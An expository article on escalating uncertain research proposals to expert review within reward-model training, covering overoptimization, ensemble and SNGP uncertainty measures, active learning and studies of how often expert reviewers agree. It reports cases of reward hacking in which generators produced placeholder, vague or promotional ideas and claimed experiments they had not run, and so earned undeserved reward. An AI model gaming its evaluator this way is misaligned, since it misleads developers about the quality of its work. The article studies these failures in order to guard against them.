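# Escalating uncertain research proposals to expert review instead of penalizing them

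## Why unfamiliar research proposals are a problem for reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts how evaluators would score a piece of text. Developers use reward models when a language model produces more text than people can read, as now happens with research proposals. A language model drafts a proposal in seconds, but an expert needs far longer to decide whether the study is worth doing, so developers of proposal-writing systems let a reward model do most of the assessment. The generator, the system that writes the proposals, learns to produce whatever scores well.

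A reward model learns from past judgments, so it is least reliable on proposals unlike those in its training data. Original proposals differ from that data almost by definition, and many bad proposals do too. The common defence is an uncertainty penalty, which lowers a proposal's score more when the reward model is more uncertain, whether the proposal is good or bad. Escalation instead sends the uncertain proposals to a human expert or a stronger AI evaluator and uses that verdict in place of the reward model's score.

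### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two proposals is better than to give each a mark, so the training data usually consist of pairs with a winner and a loser. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns such pairs into scores. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, every proposal has a hidden score r, and the chance that an evaluator prefers proposal a to proposal b depends only on the gap between their scores:

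P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit the model, developers adjust its parameters to make the evaluators' choices as probable as possible under the formula, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. The model is usually a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

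Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predicted probability that one proposal is preferred to another. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, and nobody has made the comparisons needed to rank an unfamiliar proposal.

Developers can use the finished reward model to select proposals or to train the generator. In best-of-n selection, the generator writes n proposals and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the generator so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Most developers add a term that keeps the generator close to its starting point. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

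Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, applied this design to research ideas, using citations as the evaluator. They paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, drawing on 2.1 million papers in the preprint archive arXiv. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. They used these pairs to train a judge, a language model that reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks the one it predicts has more citations. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, the judge picks a winner without scoring either paper, and it was trained by rewarding correct answers.

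Training the generator still requires a numerical reward, which comes from a small tournament. For each published paper in the training set, the generator writes eight follow-up ideas, the judge compares every idea with every other (28 comparisons in all), and an idea's reward is the share of its seven matches that it wins. After training, a panel of three other language models preferred the larger generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. Like the judge, the panel predicted which idea would draw more citations, and nobody carried out any of the proposed studies. The result shows that a generator can learn to write ideas that other models predict will be cited more. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a similar generator, trained by reinforcement learning against a learned measure of impact, which beat both the untrained model and a conventionally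 fine-tuned one under every evaluator in the study.

A judge like this can do much worse on unfamiliar material. Tong and colleagues trained a second set of judges on computer science papers alone. The larger of these scored 82.7% on computer science, against 83.5% for its counterpart trained on all fields. In physics it scored 70.9%, against 81.2%. Removing the other fields from training lowered the score by less than one point in computer science but more than ten in physics, so the lack of physics papers looks like the main cause of the physics drop. On 160 pairs of biology preprints from an archive outside the training data, the larger judge trained on all fields scored 70.6%, and the smaller one, which supplied the generator's rewards, scored 56.3%.

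Accuracy fell but did not collapse, and both judges still beat their untrained versions in biology. A later publication date does not make a paper unfamiliar in the relevant sense, since the larger judge scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training period. But all of these tests use papers that people wrote and published, which differ from the proposals a generator produces during training.

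### Overoptimization

If developers keep raising a reward model's score, at some point the score stops tracking the quality it is meant to measure, which is called overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it strictly as a regime in which raising the predicted reward lowers the true reward.

Measuring the effect takes a very large number of true judgments, which is why it long remained an anecdote. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons between answers to general instructions. Smaller reward models learned from most of those labels, and the researchers then optimized against the smaller models while watching the gold score. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, even as the score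 under optimization kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the original generator, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n selection: R(d) = d (α − β d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how soon the gain turns into a loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the decline.

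Random error alone does not produce that fall. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing the top scorer then partly rewards luck, so only half of any apparent gain is real, but quality still improves. For quality to decline, higher scores must stop indicating higher quality somewhere in the range. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, which then favors longer answers even at lengths where this is no longer true. They expect such failures outside the training data to account for most of the decline, but they did not measure this separately.

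*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the harder developers optimize, the more the generator produces responses unlike the ones that people labelled. Good average accuracy offers little protection because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a reward model can fit the observed comparisons well while optimization concentrates on the outputs where the model's errors are large.

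A proposal can be unfamiliar because it is original, or because optimization has produced a kind of proposal that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Either way, the reward model lacks relevant data, and its score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator of research ideas against a language-model judge, which compared each idea with the abstract of a real paper on the same question and returned a reward of one or zero. The generator drifted into producing overlong ideas, vague ideas and placeholders, which were phrases that only marked where an answer should go. Because the judge could see the real abstract, it filled in the missing idea during its own reasoning, found a match and gave the full reward. The paper checked its original judge against 177 examples labelled by seven experts and found that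 15% of the ideas the judge rewarded did not deserve it. A later version, in which several AI agents debated each idea, made no such errors on the same examples. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for this broader class of behaviour, which earns reward in ways the designers would not endorse, and calls the measurable decline "overoptimization".

There is also some evidence of the decline itself. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a separate reward model on each of five researchers' ratings of 2,000 ideas; two were PhD researchers and three were language models. The team then froze each reward model and trained a generator against it. They expected polished descriptions, repackaged literature and unsupported claims of completed experiments to earn undeserved reward, so they added a rewriter that strips out promotional wording and a quality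 judge that deducts points. For one of the language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, they also trained a generator without the quality judge. Terra, whose own ratings had trained the reward model, preferred the full version's idea to this generator's in 69 of 76 comparisons, and to the untrained generator's in only 60 of 76. The comparison is indirect and the evaluator is a language model, but it suggests that training on the learned score without the quality judge left the generator worse than no training.

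### The uncertainty penalty

A developer who wants to penalize uncertainty first needs a number for it. One common source is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task, whose disagreement about a proposal serves as the estimate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. They then combined the scores R₁ to R_k according to two conservative rules, both of which reduced overoptimization in their experiments:

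Worst case: R = min(R₁, …, R_k)

Uncertainty-weighted: R = mean − λ × variance

The number λ sets how severe the deduction is. Plain averaging gives much weaker protection, because one faulty model can raise the mean. If four models score a proposal at 0.5 and a fifth wrongly gives it 1.5, the average is 0.7. The worst-case rule returns 0.5, and the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1 returns 0.54. The worst-case rule has no λ to tune, but a single model that scores too low can give a good proposal a low final score.

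The rules are more closely related than they look. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a full probability distribution over the reward r of a given text and derive one pessimistic score from it:

R = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

In this formula, E is the average over the distribution and β is the weight on keeping the generator near its starting point (unrelated to the β of Gao and colleagues). A very large β gives the plain mean, and a very small one gives the worst case. For values in between, the first two terms of the formula's series expansion give the uncertainty-weighted rule, the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

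The dropped terms matter for research. The next term in the series measures skew, and it would raise the score of a proposal that will probably fail but has a small chance of a very large success. A penalty on variance alone treats that proposal the same as one with equal variance and no such upside.

### Three proposals

Suppose a generator has written three proposals. A is a sound study of a familiar kind. B is unfamiliar, and nobody knows yet whether it is good. C has a serious flaw, but its style and framing earn a high score. To keep the arithmetic simple, the penalty subtracted from each score is one standard deviation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a study of best-of-n selection, uses the general form of this penalty, which subtracts λ times an estimate of uncertainty from the score.

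| Proposal | Score | Standard deviation | Score after penalty | Under escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.60 | keeps its score |
| B: unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | goes to a reviewer |
| C: flawed but high-scoring | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | goes to a reviewer |

C, the worst outcome, ranks first by raw score. Applying the penalty puts A first, which is safe, but C would still win if the deduction were less than 0.6 standard deviations.

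B ranks below A at every penalty setting because it has a lower score and a larger standard deviation. B also came last on the raw score, so the penalty did not cause its defeat, but it did widen the gap to A from 0.15 to 0.40. If the standard deviations are accurate and the errors follow a normal distribution, B still has roughly a 31% chance of being better than A, yet it is rejected without anyone checking whether it is.

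The effect is stronger when the scores are used to train the generator. Tong and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both used an algorithm that compares each proposal's reward with the average of its group. The penalized scores average 0.43. A and C are above that average and B is well below it, so the update makes proposals like A more likely, proposals like C slightly more likely, and proposals like B less likely. Since nobody has labelled B, the reward model is just as uncertain about the next proposal of its kind, and the deduction applies again. Over many rounds this could produce research conservatism, a systematic preference for familiar, low-risk proposals over unfamiliar ones of equal or greater expected value. Whether this happens in practice would have to be tested.

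Under escalation, a reviewer examines B and C. Suppose the reviewer finds the flaw in C and rates it 0.30, but finds B sound and rates it 0.75, so B wins. If the reviewer had rated B 0.40 instead, A would have won, as it did under the penalty, and the developer would have paid for two reviews without changing the choice. Either way, the reward model gains two labelled examples of a kind that was rare in its training data.

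### What each choice assumes

Ignoring uncertainty makes sense if the reward model stays accurate on whatever the generator later produces, or if optimization stops before the peak that Gao and colleagues found. Picking the best of four proposals from a fixed generator may well be mild enough optimization. With longer training, the developer has to guess where the peak is, because finding it requires the true judgments that the reward model was meant to replace.

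A penalty is attractive mainly because it needs no reviewers. But it works only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the score is wrong, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that all members of an ensemble can share the same failure. If the five models agreed on C, its standard deviation might be 0.05, and it would win with a penalized score of 0.75. Using a penalty also assumes that losing a good proposal does little harm. This is usually a fair assumption for a chatbot, since another acceptable answer is easy to find, but an original research idea may have no substitute in the batch.

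Escalation depends on the uncertainty estimate as heavily as a penalty does. If C had a standard deviation of 0.05, it would never reach a reviewer. Escalation doesn't assume that losing an idea does little harm, but it makes two other assumptions. The first is that reviewers have enough time for all the uncertain proposals, even though a generator can produce them without limit. The second is that reviewers judge B and C better than the reward model does. This is plausible for C, because a specialist could find its flaw by reading closely. It is less obvious for B, because experts also learned their judgment from past research.

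## Finding the proposals the reward model cannot judge

Escalation needs a rule for picking out the proposals on which the reward model's score is unreliable. Reviewers would waste much of their time if they were sent every pair in which the model gives each proposal about a 50% chance of winning, because the model can also predict 50% for a very familiar kind of pair.

### Missing data and divided experts

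Suppose a reward model predicts a 50% chance that experts will prefer the first proposal in each of two pairs. One pair consists of two sound trials of similar drugs. The training data contain hundreds of similar comparisons, on which experts split evenly. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that more data will not remove it, here because experts disagree. The other pair compares a drug trial with a kind of experiment that is not in the training data. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of relevant data, and more labels can reduce it.

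Experts are evenly split on the two trials, so another verdict would leave the prediction unchanged, and the choice between the trials matters little anyway. A verdict on the new experiment could change its prediction a lot, along with the predictions for similar experiments. Only epistemic uncertainty is therefore a good reason to ask for a label.

A developer who has several plausible reward models can put numbers on this difference. Let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. The expected value of a label is then

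Information gain = H(average of the models' predictions) − average of H(each model's prediction)

The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which model was right. If every model predicts 50% for the drug trials, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If half the models predict 90% for the new experiment and half predict 10%, the average is again 50%, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain from a label is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used this quantity to choose comparisons for training reward models in robot control.

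### Predicted probabilities and ensembles

The predicted probability is the easiest measure to obtain, since the reward model already outputs it. But it doesn't distinguish divided opinion from missing data, as the drug trials show. It can also be far from 50% for a pair unlike anything in the training data, because a neural network extrapolates from whatever features the pair shares with familiar ones. A rule that sends only near ties to experts would leave the reward model to judge such a pair.

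An ensemble does better because its members tend to agree on proposals similar to their training data and disagree on others. It also takes more compute, since every member has to score every proposal. There is a further problem with models that score one proposal at a time. As Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, only the differences between these scores carry meaning, so ensemble members can give every proposal different scores and still agree on how the proposals compare.

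Suppose one ensemble member scores two proposals on the same question at 2 and 1, and another scores them at 7 and 6. Both members give the higher-scoring proposal a 73% chance of winning, so they agree completely about the comparison. But each proposal's score has a standard deviation of 2.5, which looks like high uncertainty. More comparisons would not reduce this spread, because both members fit any set of comparisons equally well. The score therefore has no single right value, and its uncertainty is not well defined.

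Developers can avoid this problem by measuring disagreement about the gap, which is 1 for both members. They can also train on absolute ratings, which fix the scale, though Xu and colleagues note that good ratings are scarcer than comparisons because they take more work. The standard deviations of proposals A, B and C in the earlier example likewise make sense only if all the models measure scores from a common reference point, such as the score of one benchmark proposal.

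A pairwise model avoids the problem. It takes both proposals as input and outputs the gap between them as one number. Every label is evidence about that number, so enough data would determine it, at least for pairs like those in the training data. Estimating the gap is then an ordinary classification problem, for which statisticians already have methods of measuring uncertainty.

### Distance from the training data

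Xu and colleagues used a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which measures how far a pair lies from the training data. Unlike an ensemble, it needs only one model and one run per pair. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, on 6,766 human comparisons of chatbot answers. They included each comparison in both orders so that the model would not learn to favor whichever answer came first.

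The model reads the prompt and both answers and condenses them into a list of numbers, h. Spectral normalization limits how much the network's layers can distort distances, so a pair unlike the training data should get an h unlike those of the training pairs. The method then turns h into D features:

φ(h) = √(2σₖ²/D) · cos(Wh + b)

W and b hold random numbers that stay fixed throughout, and σₖ² sets the scale. These features cheaply approximate a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. A weighted sum of the features gives the raw gap g between the two answers, and training adjusts the weights. After training, one more pass through the data records which combinations of features the training pairs covered. The result is a matrix C, defined through its inverse:

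C⁻¹ = τI + the sum over training pairs i of σ(pᵢ)(1 − σ(pᵢ)) φᵢφᵢᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, τ is a small starting amount, pᵢ is the predicted gap for training pair i, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model that turns a gap into a probability. For a new pair, the uncertainty u and the final predicted gap p are

u = √(1 + λ φ(h)ᵀ C φ(h)) and p = g / u

where λ sets how strongly distance counts. A pair that resembles many training pairs has a u close to 1, and u grows as the resemblance weakens.

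Suppose φ(h) has length 1 and τ = λ = 1. If no training pair points in the same direction as φ(h), then u = √2 ≈ 1.41. If 36 training pairs of length 1 point in exactly that direction, all with predictions near 50%, then u falls to about 1.05. Without correction, a raw gap of 2 would give the favored answer an 88% chance of winning. Dividing the gap by u lowers that to 87% for the familiar pair and 80% for the unfamiliar one.

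The division makes the prediction less confident but never changes which answer the model favors. The useful number for escalation is u. A near tie between two familiar proposals has a g close to 0 and a u close to 1, so it stays with the reward model. A lopsided prediction about unfamiliar material has a high u, so it goes to a reviewer.

Adding SNGP lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On RewardBench, a public set of test comparisons, the model scored 87.3%, against 87.7% for an ordinary pairwise model, and on the harder RM-Bench it scored 68.0%, against 68.7%. On both benchmarks, u was higher than on data like the training set, as it should be. Passing the pairs with the highest u to a stronger model raised accuracy more than passing on the same number chosen at random.

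Xu and colleagues tested the method on chat, safety, mathematics and code, and it may work less well on research proposals. The distance depends on what the network represents in h. A proposal that describes a new idea in stock phrases could be close to the training data, while an ordinary study in an odd format could be far from it. Developers who want u to detect original ideas would have to test separately whether it does.

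### A test on research ideas

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, ran the closest test on research ideas, using the predicted probability as the measure. They took articles published after June 2025 in eight social sciences and reduced each to a short pitch of only its research question and theoretical framing. Language models then predicted which of four journal tiers had published the article. Each field had 200 test pitches, except management, which had 120. The pitches were spread evenly over the tiers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The team fine-tuned three models per field on roughly 2,100 to 5,600 other pitches. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

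Escalation depends more on whether the models were less confident when they were wrong. In all 24 combinations of model and field, average confidence was higher on correct predictions than on incorrect ones. The difference ranged from 0.067 in management to 0.237 in psychology, so the signal was weak in management.

Gong and colleagues also measured calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each prediction and is right 80% of the time, its error is zero. The best-calibrated of the three fine-tuned models had an average error of 0.092 over the eight fields. GPT-5.5, a general model that the team prompted without fine-tuning, had an error of 0.626. It was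 right 32.4% of the time, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 95%.

The comparison is between a model trained for the task and one that was not, and newer general models may do better. It still gives developers a reason to check a general model's probabilities before using them to decide which proposals to escalate.

The fine-tuned models averaged 94.6% accuracy on the most confident tenth of their predictions, ranging from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. Gong and colleagues therefore propose acting directly on the most confident predictions and sending only the uncertain ones to reviewers. The evidence is encouraging but thin in any single field, where a tenth of the test set is only 12 to 20 pitches per model.

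The method may also work less well in practice because the uncertain remainder contains both kinds of uncertainty. The correct tier was often the model's second choice, which suggests that many uncertain pitches sit on the border between neighboring tiers. The management experts the team recruited also agreed on the tiers only slightly more often than chance would predict. Sending all of these pitches to reviewers would therefore produce many verdicts that another reviewer might reverse.

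The test pitches also came from the same journals and had the same format as the training pitches, but a generator's proposals may differ in both. When the team cut the management pitches to short idea statements, the smallest commercial model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while a larger model's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent management pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The version trained on older articles also placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues conclude that developers would need to retrain such models regularly to keep them calibrated.

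Finally, the models' confidence applies to their predictions of journals' publication decisions, which Gong and colleagues warn may favor incremental work over novel work. A model could predict those decisions accurately and confidently while undervaluing the novel proposals that escalation should protect.

### Choosing among the uncertain pairs

When there are more uncertain pairs than reviewers can read, the developer has to choose among them. Active learning studies how to choose examples for labelling so that each label improves the model as much as possible. The simplest rules score each pair separately, by the ensemble's disagreement, by entropy or by information gain. But if the generator has written thirty variants of one strange idea, these rules may rank all thirty at the top, even though verdicts on more than a few of them would add little.

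D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, values a batch as a whole. Liu and colleagues give the version for preference data, in which a comparison q contributes the information

I(q) = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ is the difference between the two proposals' features, and p is now the predicted probability that one of them wins. A comparison is more informative when the proposals' features differ greatly and the outcome is hard to predict. The method picks the batch that maximizes the determinant of the sum of these matrices (in practice, its logarithm). Suppose there are two unrelated kinds of proposal, the model starts with one unit of information about each, and every label adds one unit about its own kind. Spending ten labels on one kind gives a determinant of 11 × 1 = 11, and spending five on each gives 6 × 6 = 36. The rule therefore produces diverse batches without a separate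 requirement for diversity. However, it relies on a simplified, local approximation of the reward model, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such rules look only at how uncertain a gap is and ignore where it lies. If the confidence interval for a gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5, it is wide, but the winner is already clear. An interval from −0.3 to 0.4 is much narrower and leaves the winner open. Their rule asks for the label with the largest value of

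Remaining uncertainty = half the interval's width − |estimated gap|

The wide interval scores 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and needs no label, while the narrow one scores 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. This can save many labels. Zhao and Jun analyze a case with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. To get every winner right, a rule based on width alone needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

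Whether this helps with research proposals depends on how the developer uses the result. In a tournament like that of Tong and colleagues, only the winner of each match matters, so a clear winner needs no label. But if the developer trains a generator on the size of the score, it matters whether the gap is 0.5 or 3.5. Zhao and Jun also aim to identify every winner correctly, however close the match. Half of the 200 labels in the example go to the single near tie, where picking the wrong proposal would do the least harm.

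In Zhao and Jun's experiments on comparisons of chatbot answers, D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, which they attribute to the fact that it does not use the labels it collects. Always choosing the pair closest to 50% started slowly and caught up later. Their own rule did well throughout. In a simulation where the hard comparisons all resembled one another, choosing the closest pairs did much worse than every other method, because nearly all the labels went to that one group. A cautious developer could therefore spread early labels across many kinds of proposal, then concentrate later ones on the kinds where the winner is still unclear.

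Active learning does not reliably beat choosing comparisons at random. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty on twelve simulated control tasks, with 60 labels per task. When they chose comparisons by information gain, three of the five clearly beat random choice. When they chose by disagreement or entropy, the two methods that learned best overall gained nothing over random choice. With preference labels from crowdworkers instead of simulated annotators, none of the five beat random choice, and none fitted the labels well.

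Zhou and Biyik suggest that the crowd-sourced labels were the likely cause, because they came from people with different preferences while the models assumed a single set. Their reward models were tiny networks that took numbers describing a robot's movements as input, so the result may not carry over to text. But reviewers of research proposals also disagree, so the crowd-sourced case is the more worrying precedent. Liu and colleagues describe a partial remedy that estimates each reviewer's reliability and chooses the reviewer and the comparison together.

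These results concern only how much a label improves the reward model. The expert's verdict also replaces the proposal's own score, so sending uncertain proposals to experts can be worthwhile even if labels on randomly chosen proposals would train the model equally well.

### Testing the measure

Before relying on any measure of uncertainty, a developer should check that it predicts errors. The check needs pairs that the reward model never trained on and that already have trustworthy verdicts. The developer sorts these pairs by uncertainty, divides them into equal groups and computes the reward model's accuracy in each. The measure is useful if accuracy falls steadily as uncertainty rises. If accuracy stays about the same, escalating the most uncertain pairs will catch no more errors than escalating pairs at random.

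Xu and colleagues did this with ten groups on each of their benchmarks, and accuracy fell as u rose on both. The benchmarks had 2,985 and 11,943 pairs, which few developers of research generators could match. With 200 pairs, each of ten groups would hold 20, and an accuracy of 75% in a group would have a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Three or four larger groups would give a more reliable answer.

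The pairs should include proposals from the generator itself, preferably from late in its training, because a measure can pass the test on published papers and still fail on the odd proposals that optimization produces. Having two reviewers judge some of the most uncertain pairs also helps. If the reviewers agree with each other and the model is wrong, the measure has identified pairs where the model lacks data. If the reviewers disagree, the measure has mostly identified pairs on which opinion is divided, and escalating those will bring little benefit.

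### Confident errors

Even a measure that passes this test misses cases like proposal C, where the reward model is confidently wrong and no reviewer sees the proposal to correct the error. SNGP is no safer than an ensemble in such cases, because the formula for u includes the features of the training pairs and the model's predictions for them, but not whether the labels were right. If past evaluators consistently overrated a certain style, proposals in that style would have a low u and a high score.

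Escalation may even concentrate such errors. When reviewers mark down the flawed proposals that look uncertain, those that look certain keep their high rewards, and training makes proposals like them more common.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how badly uncorrected errors can build up. They trained language models on mathematics problems and rewarded each answer that matched the model's own most frequent answer. Performance improved at first and then collapsed, while the most frequent answers became less and less accurate. Performance stayed stable when the team left out the problems on which the most frequent answer was wrong, which suggests that the wrong answers were the main cause of the collapse. A proposal generator has a separate reward model, so its errors feed back into training less directly. They would feed back nearly as directly if the developer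 retrained the reward model on its own unreviewed scores.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the best use of a limited number of correct answers. Correcting errors at random did not prevent the collapse. Correcting the errors that most distorted the training signal worked best, but finding them requires the correct answers in advance. The team therefore trained two small classifiers on the problems already labeled. One predicted whether the model's most frequent answer was right, and the other how much correcting it would change the training signal. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, this method consistently beat training on the most frequent answers alone.

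A developer could also use reviewers' past verdicts to train a classifier that predicts where the reward model goes wrong. The classifier could catch confident errors of a kind that reviewers have already seen. To discover new kinds, reviewers must also see some proposals that the reward model is confident about, and the simplest way is to send them a random sample.

A small sample can reveal a common problem. If the reward model is wrong about 5% of the proposals it is confident about, 60 random reviews have a 95% chance of including at least one of these errors. If it is wrong about 1%, the chance is only 45%. A sample of this size will not repair the reward model, but it lets the developer estimate how often confident scores are wrong, which the escalated proposals cannot do.

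Errors among the highest-scoring proposals do the most damage, so it makes sense to sample those proposals more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose the reward model is confident about 900 proposals, and reviewers read 30 of the 100 with the highest scores and 30 of the other 800. They find six errors in the high-scoring group and one in the rest. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 20 errors among the high-scoring proposals and 27 among the others, or 5% of the 900. Without this correction, the estimated error rate would be 12%, from seven errors in 60 reviews.

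Low-scoring proposals belong in the sample too, because a random draw is the only way a reviewer can see an original proposal that the reward model confidently rates as poor.

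## Getting a reliable verdict from human experts

Escalation helps only if an expert's verdict is more accurate than the reward model's score. Developers can rarely check this directly, because nobody has run the proposed study yet. Instead, they usually check whether a second expert, working separately, reaches the same verdict. Two experts who agree may both be wrong, but if experts often disagree, a single verdict is weak evidence about the proposal.

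### A test with AI safety researchers

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this agreement on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's language models, inferred the questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some more. The model then wrote 135 new proposals of under 300 words, three for each of 45 questions.

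Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. The four first worked alone, giving every proposal an overall score from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for something a full-time researcher might propose. They also rated their confidence in each set of three proposals as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in two pairs, and each researcher revised their own scores without having to reach a consensus.

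People who have just talked to each other tend to agree, whether or not the conversation improved their judgment. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in the conversation. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
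|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

The paper's main result is that agreement rose from 53% for all judgments before discussion to 68% for strongly confident judgments after it. Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Counting only strongly confident judgments before discussion raised it to 59%. Of these figures, only 68% was clearly better than chance.

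That figure comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of them based on one researcher's judgments. Even if all 58 were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the difference between 59% and 68% could easily be due to chance. All seven researchers who gave strongly confident judgments after discussion agreed with outsiders more often on those judgments than on their solo ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but for four of the seven, the post-discussion figure comes from four comparisons or fewer.

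A simple model shows what these percentages could mean for accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each identify it with probability a and make independent errors, then

Probability of agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 53% corresponds to about 62% accuracy, and 68% agreement to 80% accuracy. Part of this gain probably comes from easier pairs. Even a perfect judge agrees with an outsider only as often as the outsider is right, so under this model the outsiders must have been right on at least 68% of these pairs. If experts share a bias, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict.

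Agreement was also higher when the difference in score was larger. When Baig and colleagues counted only strongly confident, post-discussion preferences with a gap of at least two points, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, but only 18 of the 58 comparisons were left. For proposals written for different questions, where they had more data but had to combine scores from different outsiders, agreement rose from 64% to 79%, and 135 of 830 comparisons were left. A developer who keeps only the clearest verdicts will get more reliable labels, but for a minority of the pairs.

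The team used both filters to build a set of 92 test pairs, and outsiders agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The best AI model in the study matched 60% of the labels. The 77% figure is uncertain. In the 50 pairs where a single outsider scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement, but without the four proposals that appear most often, the estimate drops to about 70%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. Because the team selected these pairs for their clear verdicts, a developer should expect lower agreement on the proposals a reward model escalates.

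In a separate round, the team compared AI-written proposals with human-written ones, without confidence ratings or discussion. Each side won about half the time, but the reviewers also agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result is weak evidence of which proposals were better. The team also picked its two favorites from 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round without saying that an AI had written them. The selectors ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

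### What discussion can fix

Averaging two reviewers' scores would take less time than having them talk. Baig and colleagues averaged each strongly confident researcher's first scores with those of the discussion partner. The averaged scores agreed with outsiders 57% of the time, no better than the 59% for the researcher's own first scores. One possible reason is that if one reviewer has misread the proposal, half of the resulting error remains in the average, while a partner who notices the mistake in discussion can correct it completely.

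The recorded conversations suggest how often this happens. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
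| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A conversation can often resolve disagreements caused by a misreading, a confusing passage or a gap in someone's knowledge of earlier work, which together account for 32% of the disagreements. Different expectations and different weightings account for 44%, and these can remain after a conversation even when neither side has made a mistake.

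In one case, a researcher preferred a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because it seemed a simple and necessary first step. The researcher's partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. After they talked, the first researcher scored the two proposals equally but still ranked the jailbreak proposal narrowly first. The partner kept the same ranking as before.

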